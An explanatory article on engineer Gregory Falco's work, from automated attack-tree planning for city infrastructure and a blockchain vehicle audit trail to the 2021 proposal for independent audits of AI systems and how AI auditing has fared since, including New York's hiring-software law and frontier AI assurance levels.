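# Gregory Falco on governing AI safety through independent audits

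## Falco's career and early work on city infrastructure and vehicle records

Gregory Falco is an American engineer who works on the cybersecurity of spacecraft, drones and other computer-controlled machines. In July 2021, while at Johns Hopkins University, Falco was lead author of "Governing AI safety through independent audits", an article with 20 authors in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The article concerns highly automated systems, which analyse data, decide by algorithm and then act on the decision automatically, as a self-driving car does. It proposes a scheme called Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS), in which a party that neither built nor runs a system or organisation checks it against set rules. The scheme is based on the "AAA" principles: risk assessments before use, an audit trail during use, and adherence to the rules of each jurisdiction.

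Before that article, Falco had worked on two comparable but narrower engineering problems: how to list the ways an attacker could break into a city's infrastructure, and how to keep a trustworthy record of the software inside a car.

### Career

Falco earned a bachelor's degree at Cornell and a master's in sustainability management at Columbia, then joined the consulting firm Accenture and co-founded its smart-cities division, according to a University of Illinois profile, *Gregory Falco*. A smart city runs services such as traffic lights and water supply through networked sensors and switches. Officials abroad asked whether the technology was secure, and Falco told MIT News, in a profile also titled *Gregory Falco*, that a closer look had shown "there was nothing going on there". He then studied for a doctorate in the Department of Urban Studies and Planning at the Massachusetts Institute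 of Technology under the negotiation scholar Lawrence Susskind, finishing his thesis, *Cybersecurity for urban critical infrastructure*, in 2018. During the doctorate he also co-founded NeuroMesh, a start-up that protects small connected devices, and became its chief executive.

Falco next did postdoctoral work at MIT and then took a post at Stanford, where the Cyber Policy Center's *People* page lists him as a Cybersecurity Postdoctoral Fellow. By 2021 he was at Johns Hopkins, though sources differ on his title. A 2021 conference biography from the SmallSat Show gives it as "Assistant Research Professor", while a 2026 biography from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission gives it as assistant professor, with a joint appointment at the university's Applied Physics Laboratory. Since 2023 Falco has been an assistant professor of aerospace and systems engineering at Cornell, where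 he directs a laboratory for the security of aerospace systems.

Falco's Johns Hopkins post was at the Institute for Assured Autonomy, according to bluShift Aerospace's *Gregory Falco* page. Assured autonomy is the engineering field that seeks evidence that automated systems will behave safely and securely. The university put $30 million into the institute. In *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) argue that the field needed it because engineers often cannot explain how a learning system reaches its output or say where it will stop working well. An adversary can exploit this, for example by making small changes to a stop sign that cause a car's vision software to misread it. The institute therefore funded work on policy and governance as well as reliability and security, and Falco's own research also combines these subjects.

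### Listing the attacks on a city

An attack tree is a diagram with an attacker's goal at the top and the sets of steps that could achieve it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, while others are grouped so that the attacker must complete all of them. Defenders use the tree to find places where one fix would block many paths to the goal. Caldera (2017), in *Towards an automated attack tree generator for the IoT*, describes the trees as slow to develop and suggests changes that would let existing tree-generating programs handle industrial machinery and the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices with a network connection.

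Caldera's supervisor at MIT was the computer scientist Howard Shrobe. In 2018 Falco, Viswanathan, Caldera and Shrobe applied the idea to cities in *A Master Attack Methodology for an AI-Based Automated Attack Planner*, published in *IEEE Access*. The first chapter of Falco's thesis covers the same method. The method uses planning, a branch of AI much older than today's language models, in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.

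A planner of this kind starts with a description of the system's devices, the software they run, and which of them can reach one another. It also needs rules that specify when each type of action is possible and what effect it has. Falco drew the rules from established classifications of cyberattacks so that the program would use the profession's shared knowledge rather than one analyst's memory.

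The program can then search backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal is for a control room to lose its camera picture. The program finds every rule whose effect is a lost picture, treats the conditions of those rules as new, smaller goals, and repeats the search for each one. A branch is complete when the system description already satisfies its condition. The program drops any branch whose condition no rule or fact can satisfy, and the remaining branches form the tree.

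People fall behind because the number of possible plans multiplies with each layer of rules. If any one of three rules can achieve a goal, and each rule has two conditions that can each be met in three ways, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 distinct plans. Adding another layer of the same shape raises the total to 3 × 27 × 27 = 2,187. In practice, Falco counts hundreds of attack variants for a single system and thousands for a city.

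The thesis uses a city's closed-circuit camera network as its worked example. Such a network has most of the features that make urban infrastructure hard to protect. It serves public safety and consists of many small devices spread over a wide area. Falco told MIT News that such devices have too little memory and processing power for ordinary security software, and that a hacker who gets into one may reach others on the same network. The agencies that run them are also poorly equipped to do the analysis by hand. In a 2019 MIT News interview, *Negotiating with infrastructure cyberterrorists*, Falco explained that city bodies lack the tens of millions of dollars that outside experts would cost and usually leave the job to one person or a small team. An automatic planner would give that team a list of the routes an attacker could take into its systems.

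Cities can use the tool to determine "all possible approaches" open to a hacker, as Falco writes in the thesis, only if its rules and system description are complete. The program cannot find an attack that uses a technique missing from the rules, or one that passes through a forgotten modem missing from the description. Writing the description is very difficult, since finding a smart city's weak points takes a detailed understanding of how its many organisations' systems fit together, as Lagerström, Xiong and Ekstedt note in *Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations of Smart Cities*.

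A single worked example can show that the method produces usable trees, but not that its rules are complete. Testing completeness would require running the planner on a system that intruders had already broken into and checking whether the tree included their route, or comparing the planner with human testers on the same network. Later work at MIT suggests that the rules need regular updates. Nguyen (2020), in *Automated attack tree generation and evaluation*, extended an Attack Planner by Shrobe, connecting it to the public catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and NIST, the US standards agency. Nguyen also had to add a tactic by hand. These catalogues record what attackers have done before, so the tree won't include a new technique until someone has described it.

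### Ranking the risks and negotiating with attackers

In the thesis, listing the attacks is the first of three steps that a city should take. The list has thousands of entries, so the second step is a risk model that ranks them to show officials where to begin. Falco built the model for the control systems that operators use to monitor and run pumps, switches and power lines, and he gave priority to the types of weakness that attackers exploit often. This is a reasonable place to start for a small team with little money. But past frequency is less useful for predicting what a well-funded attacker with a new method will do, and a power company may fear that kind of attacker most.

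The third step in the thesis, defence, concerns people rather than software. Falco proposes "defensive social engineering", in which the victim manipulates the hacker, reversing the usual tactic of hackers manipulating staff into giving away access. The main tool is negotiation during a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Falco, Alicia Noriega and Susskind developed this into a framework in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Before an attack, an agency trains its staff and writes a response plan. During one, it assesses the likely consequences of complying or refusing, takes legal advice and, if circumstances allow, talks to the attacker without committing to pay. Afterwards, it reviews events, informs the authorities and limits the damage.

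The evidence for the framework is thin. The researchers asked a sample of infrastructure operators what they would do in a hypothetical attack, and found that the operators' existing procedures could accommodate the framework. They also applied it to the 2017 attack on England's National Health Service and the 2016 theft of Uber's user data, and concluded that specific actions might have limited the harm, but any plan looks better in hindsight. In the MIT News interview, Falco also pointed to Atlanta, which refused a ransom of roughly $50,000 and then spent more than $15 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for negotiation, because a city that pays must still find out how the intruders got in and repair its systems, and it has no assurance that the criminals will keep their word.

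### NeuroMesh and the vehicle black box

NeuroMesh took a more technical approach to the same problem of weakly protected devices. The company modelled its software on botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely. Botnet programs are small enough to run on cheap hardware, and they often delete rival malicious software and block further infections. NeuroMesh built a benign program with the same properties. In the patent, Falco, Li and colleagues describe how the program sends data on network traffic to a management server, which analyses the data and prepares a security update. The server then posts the update on a blockchain, where the device collects it.

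A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. Each new block of entries contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also redo every later block. NeuroMesh overstated its security when it called its control channel "unhackable" in its entry for the MIT 100K start-up competition. The ledger makes it hard to change an update after it is posted, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who takes over the server that writes the updates.

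Two years after the thesis, Falco used a blockchain to send data in the opposite direction, from the device to the company responsible for it. In *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification* (2020), he and Joshua Siegel, an engineer at Michigan State University, set out a way to track the software in a car. An audit trail is a record of what a system did and in what circumstances, kept so that people can explain failures and assign responsibility. Aircraft have carried one for decades in the flight recorder, or "black box", after which the design is named.

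A carmaker can easily lose track of a car's software, a problem that the maker of a sealed recorder can ignore. A car may contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and the right software for each depends on the car's options and even on the production batch of a part. Dealers update these computers, manufacturers do so over the air, and owners do it themselves, sometimes with parts from scrapped cars. If the manufacturer loses track, the brakes and engine may run versions that nobody has tested together, or a seller may wind back the mileage.

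The design has three levels, all of which depend on hashing. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the string, and nobody can practically work out the data from the string.

**Level 1** runs on the car's components. At set intervals, or after an event such as a software change, each component computes a hash of its software version, the date and the time. The components store these hashes in a distributed hash table, a shared table spread across many devices, none of which holds all of it. This takes as little as 1–2 KB of memory per component, while even the smallest blockchain program takes more than 1 MB, which many components could not hold. If one component stops responding, the others can still supply its last known hash. If the engine and transmission controllers show different mileages, the mismatch points to tampering.

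**Level 2** is a master unit, usually the computer behind the dashboard screen. It hashes the whole table to make a combined fingerprint of all the software in the car. It then records this hash on the Ethereum blockchain through a "light client", a program that uses the blockchain without storing all of it. The components can then erase their oldest entries.

For cars that need extra protection against lost data, Falco and Siegel add a parity record. One component stores no data of its own, only bits chosen so that every column adds up to an even number. The first four bits of their example are as follows:

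| Component | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Telematics module | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instrument panel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Body control module (parity) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the telematics module fails and its record is lost. The remaining bits in each column add up to 0, 2, 2 and 1. Each column's full sum must be even, so the missing bits are 0 in the first three columns and 1 in the last, and the lost record was 0001. The method can recover only one lost record at a time. It is weaker against secret tampering than Falco and Siegel suggest, because an odd sum shows that a bit is wrong but not which component it came from, and someone who flips the same bit in two components leaves the sum even.

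**Level 3** belongs to the manufacturer, or to a fleet manager or agency in its place. Its server holds a full copy of the blockchain and compares each car's fingerprint with a library of acceptable ones. If none match, the server can notify a garage, send an emergency update or immobilise the car until someone reinstalls the software.

False alarms matter because the penalty is so severe, and the specification could cause them. If it is read literally, the fingerprint includes the date and time and would never match a list drawn up in advance, so an implementation would have to keep the time separate. The library could also become very large. Twenty components with three acceptable versions each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, so the manufacturer would have to limit itself to those it had tested.

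Falco and Siegel defend using a public blockchain on the grounds that an attacker would need more than half of the computing power behind the chain to rewrite the record, which would be extremely expensive for Ethereum or Bitcoin. This argument still applies to Bitcoin, but it has been out of date for Ethereum since September 2022, when the network stopped relying on computing power. Ethereum's validators now deposit ether, the network's currency, and their votes count in proportion to their deposits. An attacker would need a large share of all deposits, and would have to forfeit at least a third of all deposits to reverse entries that the network has finalised. Rewriting old entries on Ethereum is therefore still very expensive, but the expense now comes from the capital an attacker puts at risk.

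Neither version of the argument covers a record that was false from the start. Falco and Siegel observe that in existing cars, someone who rewrites a component's memory directly may leave its version label unchanged. A hash of the label would then look normal, and the blockchain would preserve it. To detect the change, the component would have to hash the installed code rather than the label, using trusted hardware.

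The black box is also only a proposed design, with no prototype or fleet trial. Falco and Siegel acknowledge that fitting it to cars already on the road would require engineers to rewrite the existing software and reassess its safety, which in many cases may not be worth the expense. They call it naïve to assume that anonymous reporting will protect owners' privacy permanently, and they leave it to manufacturers to revise their policies and obtain consent.

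Falco and Siegel expect insurers, used-car buyers and police to benefit from a public ledger. But the ledger holds fingerprints, which show an outsider only that something changed and roughly when. To learn whether the change was legitimate, the outsider needs the reference library, which the manufacturer holds. If the manufacturer approved a faulty combination of software, every affected car would pass. The provision for an agency to run the third level could prevent this if the agency also has its own grounds for deciding which combinations are safe. The record covers only which software a car was running. Falco and Siegel leave recording what the car sensed and did before a crash to later versions with more capable hardware.

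## The 2021 proposal for independent audits of AI systems

The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that convenes computer scientists to plan research, held three workshops on assured autonomy in 2019 and 2020. Howard Shrobe, Falco's collaborator on attack trees, was one of the organisers. Eight of the 2021 paper's 20 authors attended the second workshop, including Falco, who was still listed at MIT, and the paper's acknowledgements credit the participants with contributing ideas. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues describe a deadlock in *Assured Autonomy* (2020), their report on the workshops. Society cannot deploy automated systems at scale without evidence that they are safe, but complete evidence comes only from deploying them at scale. They thought certification and regulation could help break the deadlock, and they wanted public bodies to arrange outside oversight and set audit criteria.

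Two co-authors, Anton Dahbura and Cara LaPointe, were Falco's colleagues at the Johns Hopkins institute by the time the paper came out. The second-named author was Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Others came from NASA, the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Brooklyn Law School and a Singaporean government agency. Another co-author, Christopher Hart, had chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

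Another co-author, Ryan Carrier, directs ForHumanity, a US charity that promotes independent audits. Carrier founded it in 2016 after 25 years in finance, and IAAIS is the official name of its audit programme, according to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*. Falco and Shneiderman were ForHumanity fellows, volunteers who, according to the charity, review the audit criteria and elect most of the board from their own ranks. The paper discloses all three connections. They don't discredit the argument, but ForHumanity licenses its rules to auditors and so had an interest in regulators adopting the scheme.

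### The problem and the systems in scope

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 sets, justice and fairness in 68, and the avoidance of harm in 60. They consider these principles worthy but of little practical help to people who design or run AI systems. A company can endorse transparency without anyone checking what it discloses, and no single organisation could check every company. They propose turning existing laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that many independent auditors can apply.

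The paper covers "consequential, life-critical" uses of highly automated systems by major organisations, such as those in health care, transport and financial trading. Safety here includes physical, emotional and financial safety. Falco and colleagues do not cover effects on the environment and social justice, and they expect each industry to decide which of its systems need an audit.

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that gets a flat tyre. A local garage repairs it, but the repair throws off the car's sensors and the car crashes. The paper uses this example only to discuss insurance, but it can illustrate the whole scheme. Suppose the repair leaves the forward sensor pointing one degree away from the car's direction of travel. If a pedestrian is standing 50 metres ahead, the car will locate them almost 90 centimetres to one side of their true position, which may be enough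 for its software to treat the road as clear.

### The AAA principles

The first principle requires an **assessment** of risks before anyone uses the system. The developer lists the possible harms, usually rates each by its probability and severity, and sets out how to reduce it. Engineers can prove mathematically that some well-understood features are safe, but where they cannot list every situation the system may encounter, they need other methods, such as stress tests. The carmaker's assessment should include the risk that wheel repairs will disturb the sensors. As a precaution, the car could test its sensors at every start and disable self-driving until a technician has corrected any error.

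This works only if someone thinks of tyre repairs in advance, and a mechanic might well do so before a software engineer. Falco and colleagues acknowledge that developers can overlook risks, and they want assessments to draw on the people who use a system or are affected by it. They point to commercial aviation, where manufacturers, airlines, employees, regulators and researchers look for safety problems together.

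Falco and his co-authors also want a "building code" for highly automated systems, a minimum specification like those for buildings. Other researchers had proposed such codes for general software and medical devices, but nobody had written one for highly automated systems, and the paper leaves the task to future research. This is a serious gap because, without a minimum specification, an auditor can confirm that a carmaker assessed the sensor risk but has no agreed basis for judging whether the precautions are good enough.

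The second principle is an **audit trail**, modelled on the flight recorder. For the car, it would need to record the sensor readings, the software's decisions and the service history. After the crash, investigators could see that the sensor error began on the day of the repair. The vehicle black box that Falco designed with Joshua Siegel would probably miss this, because it tracks software and a tyre repair doesn't necessarily change it.

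Falco and colleagues stress that a recorder is only part of an investigation. People must also interview witnesses, examine the wreckage and work out what happened. In 2021, investigators of accidents involving robots and similar AI systems had neither a standard recorder nor a standard procedure. Each industry would have to choose what to record. A medical device might log every keypress and its time. Financial firms already record each trade but may need more detail on how software contributed to it.

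Airlines report individual incidents voluntarily, and the public sees only an approved analysis of the combined data. Falco and colleagues want to go further and make disclosure of anonymised records, including those of near misses, mandatory. If ten other cars had swerved late after tyre repairs, a researcher could then find the pattern before anyone died. Keeping the records anonymous would be difficult, though, because the time and place of a crash are often enough to identify the people in it.

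**Adherence**, the third principle, means following the rules of each place and industry in which a system operates. The self-driving car might have to meet a national rule on sensor checks and a state rule on who may repair it. Falco and colleagues propose a national oversight board for each industry, with local chapters where needed, to decide doubtful cases. They also describe a stricter option in which a local network enforces the rules directly. Such a network could keep the repaired car out of automated mode until it received proof of a sensor check, but the network would become a target for attackers.

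Falco and his co-authors concede that this plan would multiply the number of regulators, each of which needs money and staff. They argue that many small boards could adapt faster than one large agency and would be worth the cost in the long term, but they do not estimate the cost or the benefit. The plan also departs from the financial auditing system they use as a model, in which one agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees the accounts of all US public companies.

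### Pass-or-fail rules and their enforcers

Under IAAIS, an auditor would judge a company against rules with only two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant. ForHumanity argues that auditors given vague criteria will presume non-compliance out of caution, and it rules out certificates of partial compliance. "The operator must keep a record of a sensor check after every wheel repair" would therefore be a much better rule than "The car must be safe after a repair", because two auditors could disagree about whether a car is safe.

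A company that passes an audit may still not have followed every rule. ForHumanity marks its own rules SHALL, SHOULD or MAY. A company must meet every SHALL rule, but it can satisfy a SHOULD rule by documenting why it accepted the risk of not complying. If the sensor check were a SHOULD rule, a taxi fleet could skip it, write down its reasons and pass.

The paper names three groups that could make companies submit to audits. The table shows how each group could pressure companies and how it could use the audit record in the tyre case.

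| Enforcer | Lever | Use of the record after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Refusing cover or raising its price | Establish whether the garage, carmaker or operator caused the crash, and so whose policy pays |
| Courts | Awarding damages | Decide whether each party took reasonable care, for example whether the garage should have checked the sensors |
| Government agencies | Fines, closures and financial incentives | Look for the same fault in other cars and require sensor checks after wheel repairs |

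Insurers need to know the cause and cost of an accident, which in the tyre case would require a "chain of custody". Everyone who works on the car, including the garage, would need insurance and accreditation for that type of system. Falco and colleagues expect audits to spread widely if insurers require them, since most companies rely on insurance. Insurers could also reward good records with lower premiums, according to UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe* (2021), a University of Maryland article on the proposal. But an insurer that insists on audits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the largest technology companies can afford to cover their own losses.

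Courts would set standards case by case. If a self-driving car killed a pedestrian its sensors had missed, a court might decide that reasonable care required a "guardian driver" in the front seat, ready to take over. As the technology improved, the court might instead expect the company to keep its training data up to date. Companies would also try to shift the blame. In medicine, a doctrine called "competent human intervention" has moved liability from device makers to the professionals who use the devices, and a carmaker could similarly try to blame the garage.

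The threat of lawsuits may discourage companies from keeping honest records. In aviation, US law partly addresses this problem by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits, which separates investigation from blame. An IAAIS record would be used for both, so a carmaker would have a reason to log as little as the rules allowed. As a partial solution, Falco and colleagues propose a no-fault fund, similar to workers' compensation, that would pay victims without proof of blame and leave companies freer to learn from their mistakes.

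Government agencies have the strongest powers, since they can fine a company or shut it down. The paper nevertheless recommends starting with incentives while regulators learn about the risks. These could be tax benefits for audited companies or conditions on public money, like the one in the 2009 US stimulus package that tied subsidies for electronic health records to "meaningful use" of them. However, incentives are voluntary, so careful companies will accept them first, and a fleet operator that skips its sensor checks can decline them.

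### The comparison with financial auditing

The paper's main evidence that such a system can work is the history of US accounting. According to the paper, Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) were put in place in 1973, the SEC made public companies adopt them in less than 18 months, and the result was a robust "infrastructure of trust". ForHumanity gives much the same account in its own material, including *Comments of ForHumanity in the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021).

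Accounting standards actually developed much more slowly. The profession had agreed on five broad accounting principles with the New York Stock Exchange before the Securities Act of 1933 required independent accountants to certify companies' financial statements, as the SEC's chief accountant recounted in *The SEC and the Accounting Profession* (Burton 1973). From 1938 the SEC presumed that accounts were misleading if their methods lacked "substantial authoritative support". By 1951 the standard auditor's certificate already contained the words "generally accepted accounting principles" (King 1951).

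The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a new rule-making body, began in 1973. That December, the SEC announced in its *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973) that it would treat the board's standards as authoritative. The same statement kept the earlier standards in force unless the board changed them. The board's predecessors had issued 51 bulletins and 31 opinions, according to the Financial Accounting Foundation (1977). The SEC could act quickly because audits had already been compulsory for 40 years and it was recognising a new body to take over an existing set of rules.

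When IAAIS was proposed in 2021, AI auditing had no general legal mandate and no body of tested rules comparable to accounting's. Accountants improved their methods by learning from failures. In the McKesson & Robbins case of 1938, executives had forged records and invented assets, and the profession then extended its audit procedures. AI auditors should expect to learn from failures too, and some of those failures may kill people.

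Financial audits also had a natural audience in banks, which lend on the strength of company accounts. For this reason, the Federal Reserve took an interest in the quality of those accounts as early as 1914. The pedestrian in front of the repaired car has no such dealings with its maker, and so cannot ask for an audit. Investors might fill some of this gap, as a former OpenAI policy chief suggested in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), though their first concern would be protecting their money.

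### Enron and the auditors' incentives

Falco and colleagues treat the collapse of Enron as an exception caused by fraud. The energy company failed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Carrier calls the case an extreme outlier among thousands of uneventful audits. He notes that in 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit would have put the larger fee at risk. He adds that fraud will always defeat a transparent system, because clear rules also show dishonest people how to get around them.

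That last admission is a problem for a scheme of pass-or-fail rules. Carrier acknowledges that Enron and Andersen designed contracts to fit loopholes in the accounting rules. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, congressional committees examined lax accounting and auditing standards as well as Andersen's conduct. So Enron cannot be explained as just a few people breaking sound rules. A carmaker could similarly exploit a rule on "wheel repairs" by classing the work as maintenance.

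Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. ForHumanity's licences include similar restrictions. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. The 2021 paper proposes no equivalent body to re-check AI audits, and the PCAOB's results suggest that AI audits need one. Inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Thomson Reuters, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The rate for all firms was 39% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*).

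These figures overstate the problem in a typical audit because inspectors mostly pick risky ones. The accounts may also be correct even when the auditor gathered too little evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the latest improvement, in which the four firms' rate fell well below the 17% that the earlier trend would have produced. Still, financial auditors often fall short despite decades of practice and a permanent inspector, so new AI auditors without an inspector would probably do worse.

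Falco and colleagues concede that IAAIS auditors were not yet legally liable for false or inaccurate reports and would risk mainly their reputations. This undercuts their claim that the auditor would provide a "liability shield" for society. They suggest that professional societies, trade organisations or federal bodies could license auditors and fine or disbar those who behave unethically. Ideally, the penalty would outweigh anything a company could pay for a false report.

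Arthur Andersen surrendered its US licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction and never recovered, even though the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. Yet the threat of losing those licences had not deterred the firm during its work for Enron. The threat also depends on the regulator continuing to use it. The PCAOB's fines fell by half in 2025, to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

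### Systems that keep learning

A self-driving car can change after it passes an audit, through new software or maintenance, whereas a company's accounts for a past year are fixed. Topcu and colleagues had warned that checks at the design stage would probably be insufficient for systems that learn, and they called for engineers to keep retesting their assumptions after deployment.

The 2021 paper includes part of this advice. It describes internal assessments and audits as annual processes, but also recommends that assessments track "model drift", in which a system's assumptions become less accurate over time. Every change would need fresh tests, and insurers could require continuous logs. Carrier and colleagues similarly call for real-time monitoring against limits set in advance. But they exclude NTSB-style testing of finished systems from the IAAIS criteria, except for checks that a system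 remains valid, reliable and within its limits.

Pass-or-fail rules can work for a changing system if the limit is measurable and the check is frequent. A rule that the sensor must point within a fifth of a degree of its correct direction at every start would have caught the tyre fault. Such a rule is much harder to write for the software that recognises pedestrians, because evidence about its reliability is statistical. Suppose the rule allows the software to miss at most one pedestrian in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million varied encounters without a miss, since software that missed exactly one in a million would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

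In practice, auditors would often check procedures, such as whether the company retested the software after each update. These checks would expose a company that did no testing. But a company can follow every procedure and still put a dangerous car on the road if the tests are too easy, and auditors have no equivalent of a building code to judge the tests against.

Falco and colleagues accept that their framework needs testing and refinement on working systems, and the paper includes no trial audit. A useful trial would have two auditors examine the same fleet separately to see whether they agreed. It would then compare crash rates in fleets that passed and fleets that failed.

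## What has become of the audit idea since 2021

By June 2026, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, had counted 180 citations of the 2021 article. Other researchers had clearly noticed it, but a citation can be a passing mention and does not show that anyone has tried the scheme. We can learn more from places that made AI audits compulsory. Four months after the article appeared, New York City passed a law requiring audits of software that helps employers choose staff. By 2026, lawmakers had turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of their measures resemble IAAIS, though this does not show that the article influenced them.

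### New York City's law on hiring software

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

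The audit is a short calculation. The auditor works out the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides every rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer can keep using the tool however low its published ratio is, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

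For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The law leaves each employer to decide whether its software is covered, so this figure is not a compliance rate. An employer without a report might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have concluded that its software was exempt. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

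City rules make the exemption easy to claim. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. A company whose recruiters read each application alongside the score can decide that it needs no audit. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had an incentive to decide that the law did not apply to them.

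Even a published audit could hide bias. One employer often has too few candidates for a reliable result, so an auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one firm, a ratio of 0.5, and 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women at the other firms. The combined rates are 50% and about 48%, so the published ratio is 0.95, close to parity. The calculation also leaves out age and disability and does not test whether people with high scores do the job well.

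In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people working under the law and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The city did little to enforce the law. Its consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough about the software to complain. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to the office's 2025 report, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*.

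The pass-or-fail rules of IAAIS would have fixed one of these faults by requiring the city to choose a minimum ratio. They would not have fixed the problem of scope, because IAAIS leaves scope to each industry. This gives companies much the same way to avoid an audit as New York's employers had.

### Who pays the auditor and who writes the standards

Local Law 144 disqualifies auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a more lenient one the next year. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. They want a public body to accredit and oversee auditors, along with legal protection and guaranteed access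 for auditors the company did not hire.

The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

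The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. A smokestack reading is also much easier to check than a judgement about an AI company's safety practices. Still, Gujarat's usual system, in which the company picks and pays the auditor, failed badly even with a simple numerical limit. A regulator could copy the central fund by charging AI companies a levy. Assigning auditors at random would be harder while only a few organisations are competent to audit frontier models.

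*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) adds the criticism that fixed audit standards can do harm, because AI changes quickly and a company can point to an outdated certificate as proof of safety. The paper proposes a permanent board that would keep revising both the standards and the auditing methods, and it draws on the experience of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such a board would help supply the "building code" that the 2021 paper called for but did not write. But the board would need experts, and many of them work for the companies it would set standards for.

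### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan so far for auditing the developers of frontier models. Auditors would see confidential information, check the company's safety claims against it, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is OpenAI's former policy chief and the founder of the audit institute AVERI. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and so, like ForHumanity, stand to benefit from demand for outside checks.

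The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says. The examples in the table illustrate what this could mean in practice.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, about a particular system | A released model that helps with cyberattacks when tested | A riskier model that staff use internally and the company has not mentioned |
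| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer company statements, covering the company as a whole | Safety staff whose warnings managers routinely overrule | Records that the company has carefully falsified |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Some false records, through independent checks | A thorough and well-hidden deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to rule out significant deception | Any deception large enough to change the conclusion | Minor deception, and dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |

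Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. Even a good audit in 2026 therefore depends partly on the company's honesty, but readers can at least see this if the report states the audit's level.

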